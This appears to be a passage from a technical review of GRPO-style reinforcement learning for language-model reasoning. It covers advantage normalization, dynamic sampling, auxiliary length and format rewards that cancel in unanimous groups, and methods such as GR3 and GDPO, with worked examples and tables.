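Their explanation is that lopsided groups add more noise relative to their useful signal. GRPO's squared advantages add up to $G$ in every mixed group, so a group with one correct response out of sixteen adds as much random variation to the update as an evenly split group, but its useful signal is only about half as large ($\sigma$ is 0.24 instead of 0.5). When the trainer reuses a batch for several updates, the large advantages also quickly push probability ratios to the clipping limit, and clipping then removes much of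 the signal.

Accuracy on AMC, a set of competition problems, fell below 5% partway through training with GRPO's normalization but stayed above 10% with the batch-wide divisor. Both figures are far below the 71.1% that Bian and colleagues report on AMC for their finished 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the comparison probably comes from a different setup. It supports the batch-wide divisor when correct answers are scarce, but provides little evidence about runs where most groups contain a good mix of right and wrong answers.

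### Groups that teach nothing

With accuracy as the only reward, unanimous groups have zero variance and produce no update. A group is unanimous with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that all $G$ responses are correct, and the second the chance that all are wrong.

| Chance of a correct answer | Zero-variance groups, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
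| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups help a lot at 90% and very little at 99%. On Big-Math as a whole, the formula gives 44% zero-variance groups with eight responses per group, 32% with sixteen and 17% with sixty-four. Bay and Yearick checked the figure for eight by drawing groups from the recorded attempts and got 43%. They describe the 11.2% of problems that Llama solved in none or all of its 64 attempts as silent at every group size. But a problem with no correct answers in 64 attempts could still have a small chance of success, so more sampling would produce a correct answer to some of these problems.

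As the policy improves, groups with no correct answer become less common and groups with only correct answers become more common. In TRiMS, groups with no correct answer made up more than half of all groups early in training, and their share then fell. *DAPO* reports that the share of questions with only correct answers kept rising during training. A fixed set of questions therefore tends to waste samples on hard questions at the start and on easy ones at the end.

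A zero-variance group still counts in the batch average, so it makes the average update smaller. If 44% of 512 questions produce such groups, only about 287 questions contribute to the step, so the update is also noisier relative to its size.

### Dynamic sampling

DAPO keeps the number of contributing questions constant. Each training step works as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of questions and samples $G$ responses to each from the current policy.
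2. The checker marks every answer right or wrong.
3. The trainer discards unanimous groups and puts the mixed ones in a buffer.
4. If the buffer is not yet full, the trainer draws more questions and repeats these steps with the same policy.
5. Once the buffer is full, the trainer computes advantages and updates the policy.

If a share $u$ of groups is unanimous, filling the buffer takes $1/(1-u)$ times as many groups on average. At 44%, the trainer samples about 914 questions to collect 512 mixed groups. At 80%, it samples five groups for every one it keeps, so the amount of sampling rises steeply once the policy reliably answers most of the training questions correctly.

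With larger groups, the trainer discards fewer groups but does not necessarily generate fewer responses. With $p=0.9$, it generates about 14 responses for each mixed group of eight and about 20 for each mixed group of sixteen. The larger group takes about six more responses but gives a better estimate of $p$.

*DAPO* argues that the additional sampling hardly slows training. In a synchronized system, each step has to wait for the longest responses, and shorter ones can finish on idle hardware in the meantime. The run also needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. The point about idle hardware depends on spare capacity, because extra responses take extra time when the hardware is already busy. If the trainer checks the buffer only after a round finishes and the buffer is short, training also has to wait for another round of long responses.

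Unless there are auxiliary rewards, the discarded groups would have contributed nothing anyway. Filtering also leaves the balance between questions as it was. A hard question survives the filter less often, but its average update is larger when it does survive, and the two effects cancel exactly. If $g$ is the update from one sampled group, the average over the buffer is

$$\mathbb E[g\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{\mathbb E[g]}{P(\text{mixed})}$$

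where both averages run over questions as well as responses. The expected direction stays the same, and only the length changes. Dynamic sampling therefore works like a larger learning rate combined with a larger, less noisy batch.

This holds only if the trainer replaces the question, as DAPO does. If it kept drawing new responses to the same question until the group contained both right and wrong answers, hard and easy questions would gain weight. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the version of DAPO learned the hardest questions fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation seems to have redrawn responses to the same question, so that result does not apply directly to DAPO itself.

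Adding dynamic sampling raised DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025), however, the best overall results came from DAPO without dynamic sampling. That study trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and tested them on general reasoning benchmarks. The benefit of dynamic sampling probably depends on how many groups have answers that are all right or all wrong. A fair test would give runs with and without dynamic sampling the same number of generated responses, since the run without it could use the extra responses for a larger batch.

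### Are the remaining advantages biased?

Two papers from 2026 argue that keeping only mixed groups distorts the advantages. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the group mean with the policy's true success rate $p$. On average, the two are equal over all groups but differ among mixed groups unless $p$ is one half, because dropping all-wrong groups removes the lowest means and dropping all-correct groups removes the highest.

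Take $p=0.1$ and groups of eight. The average share of correct responses in mixed groups is

$$\mathbb E[\hat p\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}=\frac{0.1}{0.57}\approx0.176$$

Training thus compares each response with a baseline of 0.176 on average, although the true success rate is 0.1. Every mixed group in this example overestimates the success rate, because even one correct response out of eight gives a group mean of 0.125. On average, mixed groups overestimate the policy's success rate on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones.

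Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error. With the true mean and standard deviation, a correct response at $p=0.1$ would have a normalized advantage of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, but in a group of eight it can never exceed 2.65. Yang and colleagues prove that the normalized advantage of a correct response is too low on average whenever $p$ is below $1/G$, and too high whenever $p$ is above $(G-1)/G$.

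Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, look at right and wrong answers separately. They calculate how much larger the average advantage is among mixed groups than among all groups:

$$\alpha_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1}{1-p^{G-1}},\qquad \alpha_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}$$

At $p=0.1$ with eight responses, the factors are 1.00 for correct answers and 1.92 for wrong ones. With sixteen responses, the factor for wrong answers falls to 1.26. The paper concludes that on hard questions dynamic sampling teaches the policy to avoid the wrong answers it has seen, when it should be learning as much as possible from the rare correct ones.

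The formulas are right, but this interpretation goes too far. At $p=0.1$, a wrong response has a 48% chance of landing in a group where the other seven are also wrong, in which case GRPO gives it an advantage of zero. Dynamic sampling removes these zeros from the average, which makes the average penalty 1.92 times as large, but it does not change the advantage of any response it keeps. The advantages in every mixed group, one with both right and wrong responses, still sum to zero. Yang and colleagues state that their result also applies only to mixed groups. Groups that are all right or all wrong contribute no update, so the expected direction of training is the same with or without them.

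Both papers nevertheless propose changes that improved accuracy. Yang and colleagues keep a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate and compare each group's success rate with it. If the group did worse, they multiply the advantages of its correct responses by $e^{M}$ and those of its wrong ones by $e^{-M}$, where $M$ is the absolute difference between the two rates. If the group did better, they swap the factors. They also multiply every advantage by a constant.

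Suppose the running estimate is 0.5 and one response out of eight is correct. Then $M$ is 0.375 and, ignoring the constant, the correct response's advantage rises from 2.65 to 3.85, while the others go from −0.38 to −0.26. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this adjustment raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% with GRPO and from 46.8% to 49.5% with DAPO. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold gave 47.8% to 48.1% with GRPO, so most of the gain there does not depend on the running estimate.

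Gan and colleagues double the advantages of correct responses when fewer than half the group is correct. On seven mathematics benchmarks, their method scored about 5 percentage points higher on average than the best of GRPO, DAPO and a third variant, with both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. They compared the best checkpoint of each run after 200 steps of training.

These gains are evidence that rare correct answers deserve more emphasis, regardless of the argument about bias. They seem to conflict with the view that GRPO already gives hard questions too much weight. But both positions can be right, because dividing by the standard deviation scales a group's correct and wrong responses by the same factor, while the new methods strengthen the correct ones relative to the wrong ones. The advantages then no longer sum to zero, and the policy gets a net push towards the rare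 solution.

### Learning from unanimous groups

None of these methods produces a training signal from a group in which every attempt failed. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second signal that does not depend on comparing rewards. It is designed for models that use tools or act over many steps, where failed attempts are common.

After each failed attempt, the model writes a prediction of possible pitfalls from the original task alone. A frozen copy of the model then assesses that prediction token by token, also using the failed attempt, the reference answer and, where available, a note on the error. Training moves the first model's token probabilities towards the copy's. This extra loss is added to the ordinary GRPO loss with a weight of 0.01. The trained model does not have to write out such predictions when it solves a task.

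In the most extreme test, with a 2-billion-parameter model, 98% of groups had only failures. Ordinary training ended with a success rate of 0.0%, and adding the new loss raised it to 60.6% with the same number of attempts. On Qwen3.5-4B, where rewards were less scarce, the average over three mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 56.3%.

Part of this improvement may come from better information. GRPO uses only whether an answer was right, while the frozen copy has access to the reference answer. The main experiments used only the predictions about pitfalls, so the policy presumably still learned nothing from groups in which every attempt succeeded. The method can also learn from successes if the model predicts what knowledge a task will require. In either form, the model must generate an extra text for each attempt it learns from, so every step takes more compute.

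## Adding rewards together before normalizing

With accuracy as the only reward, a unanimous group produces no update. An auxiliary reward changes that. The usual way to include one is to multiply its score by a weight and add the result to the accuracy reward:

$$R_i=c_i+w\,s_i$$

$c_i$ is the accuracy reward, $s_i$ now stands for the auxiliary score, and $w$ is the weight. GRPO's normalization cancels $w$ in unanimous groups, although a developer who sets it to 0.1 probably expects the auxiliary score to matter about a tenth as much as accuracy.

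### Why the weight cancels

In a unanimous group, every response has the same accuracy reward $c$. The mean total reward is $c+w\operatorname{mean}(s)$, so each response differs from it by $w\,(s_i-\operatorname{mean}(s))$. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the standard deviation, and multiplying by $w$ scales it by $w$. For any positive weight, the advantage is therefore

$$A_i=\frac{w\,(s_i-\operatorname{mean}(s))}{w\operatorname{std}(s)}=\frac{s_i-\operatorname{mean}(s)}{\operatorname{std}(s)}$$

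Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, and Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, both derive this result for length rewards.

Group B has eight correct responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. If the length score is minus the length divided by 8,000, the scores run from −0.125 to −1, with a mean of −0.5625 and a standard deviation of 0.286. The shortest response gets an advantage of +1.53 and the longest gets −1.53, whether the weight $w$ is 0.01 or 1.

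If half the answers are correct, the accuracy rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. With $w=0.1$, the length term has a standard deviation of 0.029, or about 6% of that, so the weight works roughly as intended.

The next table shows how much larger the shortest response's advantage is than the longest one's. Both responses are correct in every case. In the column with four correct answers, the other two correct responses have 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. In the column with seven correct answers, the wrong response has 5,000 tokens.

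| Weight on length | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct | All 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.92 | 3.06 |

At a weight of 0.1, a single wrong answer in a group of eight reduces the pressure on length by a factor of about 12. The policy therefore learns about length mostly from easy questions. If it answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all eight answers are correct in 43% of groups. With the same spread of lengths in every group, those groups account for about 90% of the total pressure on length. Cutting the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce that total by only about 8%.

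The small constant that GRPO implementations add to the standard deviation limits the cancellation, as Chang and colleagues' version of the formula shows. With a constant of 0.0001, lowering the weight from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the advantages at the two ends of Group B from ±1.48 to ±0.34. But a weight that small has almost no effect in mixed groups, so lowering the weight this far is not a useful way to control length.

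In a unanimous group with several auxiliary rewards, normalization cancels only a factor common to all of them. If format has a weight of 0.1 and length 0.01, a point of format still counts ten times as much as a point of length, but the two scores together determine the whole advantage.

### Format and language

Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, but one response lacks its closing think tag. If a format bonus is added to the correctness reward before normalizing, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. These values are the same however small the bonus is, so the missing tag is penalized as heavily as a single wrong answer would be.

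A much smaller difference in language scores can produce the same advantages. If seven correct responses score 0.99 on R1's language measure and one scores 0.97, that one also gets an advantage of −2.65, although it has only two more foreign words per hundred than the others. It would get the same advantage if it scored 0.50. With a language weight of 0.2, as in *ReasonXL*, the 0.02 gap between 0.99 and 0.97 changes the total reward by only 0.004.

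A borrowed technical term or an error by the language detector could easily cause a difference of that size. One precaution is to count every score above a threshold, such as 0.95, as 1. All eight responses then have the same reward, so all their advantages are zero.

The cancellation is useful at the start of training, when every response to many questions is wrong. If three of eight wrong responses have complete tags, those three get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, whatever the weight of the format reward. The policy can thus learn the format quickly even if the weight is only 0.1. Once a group has as many right answers as wrong ones, complete tags at that weight change the advantage by only about 0.2, compared with about 2 for a correct answer, so the format reward interferes little with learning accuracy.

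Some bonuses have no effect on the advantages at all:

- A bonus that every response in the group receives disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. This happens to a format bonus once every response passes the check, and always happens to a bonus that depends only on the question.
- A bonus proportional to accuracy cancels under GRPO, just as the factor of 2 does when wrong answers score −1 instead of 0. With Dobler and colleagues' reward, for example, if every correct response in a group uses the rewarded language, correct answers get 1.5 instead of 1, and the advantages stay the same.

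### Changing the weight in practice

The cancellation does the most harm with length rewards. If all eight responses in Group B were wrong, the shortest would still get an advantage of +1.53, so the policy would learn to end its responses early, as with Kimi's length score. When all eight are correct, the longest gets −1.53, a larger penalty than the −1.00 for a wrong answer in an evenly split group.

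Shortening alone does not reduce this pressure. Eight correct responses of 100 to 107 tokens would get the same advantages as Group B. On any one question, the pressure is limited because responses that are too short start to fail and the group becomes mixed. However, the model uses the same weights for all questions, so a tendency toward short responses learned on easy questions can carry over to harder ones before these failures counteract it.

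A comparison in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) fits this account well. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation with a penalty proposed by Arora and Zanette, and report results after 800 steps. The penalty reduces a correct answer's reward according to how long the response is relative to its group, and leaves wrong answers at 0. At a weight of 0.01, a correct answer can lose at most 1% of its reward.

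| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy only | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Length penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Length penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |

Changing the weight twentyfold barely affected response length. Even the 1% penalty shortened MATH500 responses by more than three quarters and lowered accuracy by 11 points. On the much harder AIME problems, responses stayed long and accuracy did not fall much. The cancellation would produce this pattern, because all-correct groups are common on easy questions and rare on hard ones.

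Li and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the penalty's formula, which divides each response's distance from the mean length by the standard deviation of the lengths. This division does make the penalty react strongly to tiny differences when responses are similar in length. But GRPO performs the same kind of division on any length reward when every response in a group is correct, so a penalty without its own division would have much the same problem.

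Wei and colleagues trained the same distilled model with a cap of 4,000 tokens and raised the weight on length from a quarter to twice the weight on accuracy. As that weight increased, average accuracy under GRPO was 47.9%, 47.2%, 48.1% and 46.1%. The lack of a trend is consistent with cancellation, but it's weak evidence because noise could hide a modest trend. Repeated runs of two other methods in the paper varied by about 0.7 to 0.9 points.

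The weight does matter when there are enough mixed groups. Chang and colleagues penalize only the part of the reasoning that comes after the model first states its final answer. On MATH500, the first complete answer matched the final one in 95.8% of responses, so this tail mostly consists of rechecking. Their reward is

$$R_i=c_i\,(1-\beta\,T_i)$$

where $T_i$ is the length of the tail in tokens and $\beta$ is the penalty per token (not the KL coefficient). They compared two values of β with GRPO for 250 steps. The lower value, 0.0002, gave 4.0% more accuracy and 4.4% less shortening than the higher one, 0.0005.

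The difference is plausible because tails averaged about 1,400 tokens. A correct answer with a tail that long scores 0.72 under the lower penalty and 0.30 under the higher one. With a 2,000-token tail, a correct answer scores 0 under the higher penalty, no better than a wrong one. This weakens the accuracy signal in mixed groups, where the weight does not cancel.

### A run that collapsed with a penalty of 0.01

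Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, conclude that even a tiny length penalty on wrong answers makes training collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on about 15,000 math problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 responses per group. Correct answers earned a brevity bonus with a weight of 0.3. The length penalty on wrong answers had a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, and every run used the same separate format reward.

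Each cell in the table gives accuracy on MATH500 (%) and the average number of tokens. The model started at 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

| Weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 84.4 / 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8 / 2,778 | 67.8 / 970 | 59.6 / 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 65.8 / 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 62.8 / 832 | 61.8 / 991 |
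| 0.10 | 86.8 / 3,874 | 82.8 / 1,812 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

All three runs with a penalty collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without it. Through step 800, that collapsed run without a penalty looks almost the same as the run with a penalty weight of 0.01. The run with the largest penalty was the last to collapse. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of the penalty, all three runs with a penalty would collapse one time in eight.

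The printed reward also favours longer wrong answers, whereas the one that Lee and colleagues analyse favours shorter ones. For a wrong answer of $L$ tokens, the printed reward is $-\beta\,(1-L/L_{\text{cap}})$, which increases with $L$, while the analysed reward is $-\beta L$, which decreases with $L$. Here $\beta$ is the weight on wrong answers and $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the cap on length in tokens. Either the code differs from the printed formula or the proposed explanation does not apply to these runs.

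Their explanation also includes a mathematical error. They argue that advantages in an all-wrong group grow without limit as the lengths become more similar, but the differences between rewards shrink along with the standard deviation, so the advantages stay bounded. In a group of two, their formula gives advantages of 1 and −1 whenever the lengths differ. In a group of 16, an advantage cannot exceed √15, or about 3.87, in absolute value. The problem is instead that normalization gives negligible differences in length advantages of normal size.

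Across all their experiments, Lee and colleagues count eight collapses in eight runs for methods that apply a continuous length signal to wrong answers, and one collapse in six runs for the other methods. This grouping does not match their printed formulas. One of the collapsed methods gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and another favours longer wrong answers. The clearest case of a penalty on long wrong answers is $c_i-0.3L_i/L_{\text{cap}}$, which ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens.

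The collapsed methods in the paper's printed list all reward correct answers for being short. The run trained on accuracy alone still had 88.8% accuracy after 1,000 steps, with a response length of 4,091 tokens. All-correct groups were probably much more common than all-wrong ones, since even on a question with a 20% success rate, all 16 answers in a group are wrong only 2.8% of the time. Pressure on correct answers in all-correct groups is therefore at least as likely to have caused the collapses as pressure on wrong answers.

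Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It lowers the bonus's weight when accuracy drops and measures length against a running average. It finished at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens. But normalization cancels this weight in groups where every answer is correct, so lowering it can't reduce the pressure to shorten answers there. ACOER's one stable run is also limited evidence, because the simpler version with a fixed bonus was stable in one of its two runs.

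### Remedies on the same group

The simplest remedy is to have no auxiliary reward. *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a purely binary reward for this reason. The next table shows several remedies for runs that need a length reward, applied to three groups with the same eight response lengths as Group B. In the mixed group, the responses of 1,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens are correct. Each cell gives the advantages of the 1,000- and 8,000-token responses. The length weight is 0.1, except in GR3, Li and colleagues' method, which has its own formula.

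| Method | All correct | All wrong | Half correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy plus length score | +1.53, −1.53 | +1.53, −1.53 | +1.09, +0.91 |
| Length score for correct answers only | +1.53, −1.53 | 0, 0 | +1.09, +0.91 |
| GR3's length factor, no filtering | +1.70, −1.36 | 0, 0 | +1.40, +0.63 |
| Accuracy plus length score, no division by the standard deviation | +0.04, −0.04 | +0.04, −0.04 | +0.54, +0.46 |
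| Accuracy plus length score, unanimous groups removed | no update | no update | +1.09, +0.91 |

Rewarding length only among correct answers fixes the all-wrong group, because all eight responses then score 0, but it leaves Group B unchanged. The penalty that reduced MATH500 accuracy to 76.0% already applied only to correct answers, so this change is not enough by itself.

LEAD sets a target length for each question, equal to the average length of the correct responses, and scores a response lower the further its length is above or below that target. If no response is correct, the target becomes the maximum length, so longer wrong answers score higher. Wei and colleagues chose this to encourage more reasoning on unsolved questions.

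In Group B, the 1,000- and 8,000-token responses are equally far from the 4,500-token target, so LEAD discourages both equally. When lengths are spread evenly like this, its length score does not favor shorter responses overall. LEAD also normalizes accuracy and length separately before combining them, as GDPO does, so its length weight does not cancel. That weight started near 0.5 and fell to about 0.07 during training.

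On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, LEAD raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 51.9% to 53.4% and cut the average response from 9,213 tokens to 3,714. On the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.2%. The training cap of 4,000 tokens probably caused much of the shortening. A version of LEAD with no weight on length also scored well on a combined measure of accuracy and brevity, although it was slightly less accurate than the starting model.

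Without a length reward, that version reached 50.6% and ordinary GRPO reached 44.6%. The two training setups therefore differ in more than how they normalize rewards, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, so their comparison can't show how much separate normalization contributes.

### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

GR3 multiplies each response's accuracy reward by a factor that falls as the response gets longer:

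$$R_i=c_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha L_i/\bar L}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. Li and colleagues used 0.33 for mathematics, so a correct answer of average length scores 0.75 and one twice as long scores 0.60.

They argue for multiplying the task reward by the length term because adding the two lets a response make up for a lower task reward by being short. With multiplication, being short adds nothing when the task reward is 0 and adds the most when it is high. In their tests, added penalties lowered the task reward at every weight they tried, while the multiplied version kept improving. Kimi k1.5's length score also led to a collapse.

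Li and colleagues attribute that collapse to Kimi's additive formula. But Moonshot trained successfully with the same formula without dividing by the standard deviation, so that division may have caused the instability in GRPO.

Li and colleagues show that when accuracy is 0 or 1, multiplying is the same as applying a length penalty only to correct answers. Multiplying has an advantage when rewards are continuous, because it doesn't need a cutoff for what counts as correct. When they trained with a learned reward model, every cutoff they tested gave worse results than ordinary GRPO.

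For Group B, multiplication alone doesn't help. The advantages at the two ends are +1.70 and −1.36, and they approach ±1.53 as α gets smaller. Li and colleagues prove that even a tiny α gives negative advantages to the longer responses in an all-correct group. GR3 therefore removes groups in which every response has the maximum reward.

For the remaining groups, they use a short calibration run to choose the largest α at which a top-scoring response of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. Unusually long correct answers can still get negative advantages.

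The next table compares the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation before training, after GRPO on accuracy alone, and after GR3. Each cell gives accuracy (%) and the average number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4 / 13,213 | 57.1 / 11,079 | 60.1 / 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4 / 14,032 | 44.7 / 12,540 | 46.9 / 8,582 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8 / 6,385 | 90.3 / 7,256 | 93.0 / 3,090 |
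| MATH500 | 92.1 / 3,994 | 92.1 / 5,006 | 94.0 / 1,764 |

GR3 was more accurate and used fewer tokens on all four benchmarks. On programming tasks, it was slightly less accurate than GRPO at this size (41.6% against 42.4% on LiveCodeBench) but used about a third fewer tokens. The results are strong, but GR3 combines multiplication, a length measure relative to the group, calibration and filtering, and the comparison with GRPO does not separate their effects. The Group B example suggests that filtering is essential.

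A small length coefficient can have a large effect, as it did in GR3's chat experiments. There α was only 0.00133, so a response twice the average length lost about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. Yet on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, Qwen3-8B's responses averaged 1,178 tokens with GR3 and 2,343 with GRPO, with scores of 92.8 and 90.6 respectively. This is probably because good responses all had rewards close to 1, so the group's standard deviation was small and dividing by it enlarged the reward differences caused by length.

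### Dropping the standard deviation

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages at the two ends of Group B are ±0.044 with a weight of 0.1 and ±0.0044 with a weight of 0.01. A correct answer in an evenly split group gets about +0.5, so the weight now controls how much length matters relative to correctness, as the developer intended. Short wrong answers are still slightly reinforced in an all-wrong group, but limiting the length reward to correct answers removes this effect.

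Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch has a similar effect. With a length weight of 0.1, the advantages at the two ends of Group B are about ±0.09 when 40% of the answers in the batch are correct, and about ±0.20 when 95% are correct. The length term therefore gains some influence as the policy improves, but far less than with group normalization.

Neither version completely removes the problem late in training. If the responses in nearly every group all get the same correctness reward, most of the remaining gradient comes from the length reward, even at a low weight. That gradient is small, but AdamW largely offsets its small size, so the policy may still change quickly in response to length.

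Without division by the standard deviation, the format signal is weaker at the start of training. When all answers are wrong and three of eight responses have complete tags, a format weight of 0.1 produces advantages of +0.063 for the tagged responses and −0.038 for the others, instead of +1.29 and −0.77. A developer who drops the division may need a larger format bonus to teach the tags.

### Filtering on accuracy

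Removing unanimous groups ensures that auxiliary scores affect only groups with both right and wrong answers. The filter has to count correct answers, as DAPO's dynamic sampling does, because a filter that removes groups with identical total rewards would keep Group B.

Chang and colleagues recommend DAPO for this reason. On the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, GRPO needed 250 steps to match the accuracy that DAPO reached after 50, and 600 steps to get responses as short as DAPO's were at that point. But Chang and colleagues attribute DAPO's speed to its penalty for overlong responses, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of filtering. It also doesn't account for the extra responses that DAPO samples at each step.

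The finished 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 44.7%, while using less than half as many tokens. The tests cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, which left some of the starting model's longer responses without an answer. Accuracy stayed almost the same on MATH500 and Minerva, where the starting model's responses were shorter on average, so some of the overall gain probably comes from finishing within the token limit.

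Filtering does not fully prevent normalization from changing the effective weight of the length reward. A group with one wrong answer passes the filter, and its smaller standard deviation makes the length term about 50% larger than in an evenly split group.

It also has two drawbacks. The policy can no longer learn format from groups where every answer is wrong, which may be most groups early in training. It also discards the all-correct groups that Song and Zheng's method relies on, where shortening a response carries the least risk. If wrong answers get no length reward, one compromise is to keep all-wrong groups until the policy has learned the format, then filter them out.

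Unanimous groups might also be worth keeping if auxiliary scores help the policy choose between equally correct solutions. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, tested this on 30 AIME problems with Qwen3-1.7B. They had no reference answers, so they treated the most common answer in each group as correct. They also adjusted the rewards of responses with that answer by up to 0.05 in either direction, based on how the model's uncertainty varied over the text. They note that the adjustment's weight approximately cancels in normalization when all the answers agree.

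Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% without the adjustment, 27.6% with it, and 26.0% in a control run with random scores. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement over random scores ran from −0.06 to 2.54 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Gwak and Ritter acknowledge that part of the benefit may come just from adding variation to unanimous groups. Tests of new auxiliary rewards in GRPO should include a random-score control, because even meaningless scores get full-sized advantages in a unanimous group.

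## Normalizing each reward separately

Adding rewards before normalizing also hides which of them a response earned. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn one point for accuracy and one for format. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one point, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1. If the better response earns both points, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and +1 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling.

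Responses within a group can also tie. When accuracy and format have equal weights, a wrong answer with the required tags gets the same total as a right answer without them. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO treats any two responses with the same weighted total alike, whichever rewards make up that total.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that this loss of detail makes training with several rewards less accurate and sometimes unstable. The tie is the weaker part of their case because it results from the equal weights, and a developer can break it by giving format a weight of 0.5. But no choice of weights makes GRPO distinguish a group with totals of 0 and 1 from one with totals of 0 and 2, and in unanimous groups the weight on a single auxiliary reward cancels out.

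### GDPO step by step

Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes only how the advantages are computed:

1. For each reward $k$, subtract the group's mean of that reward and divide by the group's standard deviation of that reward. This gives response $i$ a separate advantage $A_{k,i}$ for each reward.
2. Add these advantages with the developer's weights: $A_i=w_1A_{1,i}+\dots+w_nA_{n,i}$.
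3. Subtract the mean of $A_i$ over the whole batch and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

The advantages in each group sum to zero after step 2, so the batch mean is zero and step 3 only divides every question's advantages by the same number. This keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. When Liu, Dong and colleagues left out step 3, some runs failed to converge.

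Before step 3, GDPO gives the two responses in the example advantages of −1 and +1 when the better one earns one more point than the other, and −2 and +2 when it earns two more.

The next table compares the two methods on three groups of eight responses. The first is Group A with tags added, where two answers are right and four responses have tags. In the second, four answers are right and only one response lacks tags, and its answer is right. In the third, every answer is right and one response lacks tags. Accuracy has a weight of 1, and the column headings give the weight on format. The GDPO values are from before step 3.

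| Group | Responses | GRPO, weight 1 | GDPO, weight 1 | GRPO, weight 0.1 | GDPO, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few right, half tagged | 1 right, tagged | +1.89 | +2.73 | +1.84 | +1.83 |
| | 1 right, untagged | +0.38 | +0.73 | +1.61 | +1.63 |
| | 3 wrong, tagged | +0.38 | +0.42 | −0.46 | −0.48 |
| | 3 wrong, untagged | −1.13 | −1.58 | −0.69 | −0.68 |
| Half right, most tagged | 3 right, tagged | +1.29 | +1.38 | +1.05 | +1.04 |
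| | 1 right, untagged | −0.77 | −1.65 | +0.84 | +0.74 |
| | 4 wrong, tagged | −0.77 | −0.62 | −1.00 | −0.96 |
| All right, most tagged | 7 right, tagged | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.04 |
| | 1 right, untagged | −2.65 | −2.65 | −2.65 | −0.26 |

At equal weights, GDPO breaks the tie in the first two groups, but in opposite directions. Passing a check rather than failing it raises a response's advantage by 1 divided by that reward's standard deviation, so the reward with the more lopsided split counts for more. In the first group that reward is accuracy, and the untagged right answer gets the higher advantage. In the second it is format, and the untagged right answer gets a negative advantage more than twice as large as that of the wrong answers. Most groups look like the second once the policy has learned the format.

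At a weight of 0.1, the two methods nearly agree in the mixed groups. They differ in the unanimous group, where GDPO makes the penalty for the missing tag a tenth as large and GRPO doesn't change it. Similarly, in Group B with a length score, the advantages at the two ends are ±0.15 with GDPO and ±1.53 with GRPO. This seems a better reason to use GDPO than the number of distinct advantages, which Liu, Dong and colleagues emphasize.

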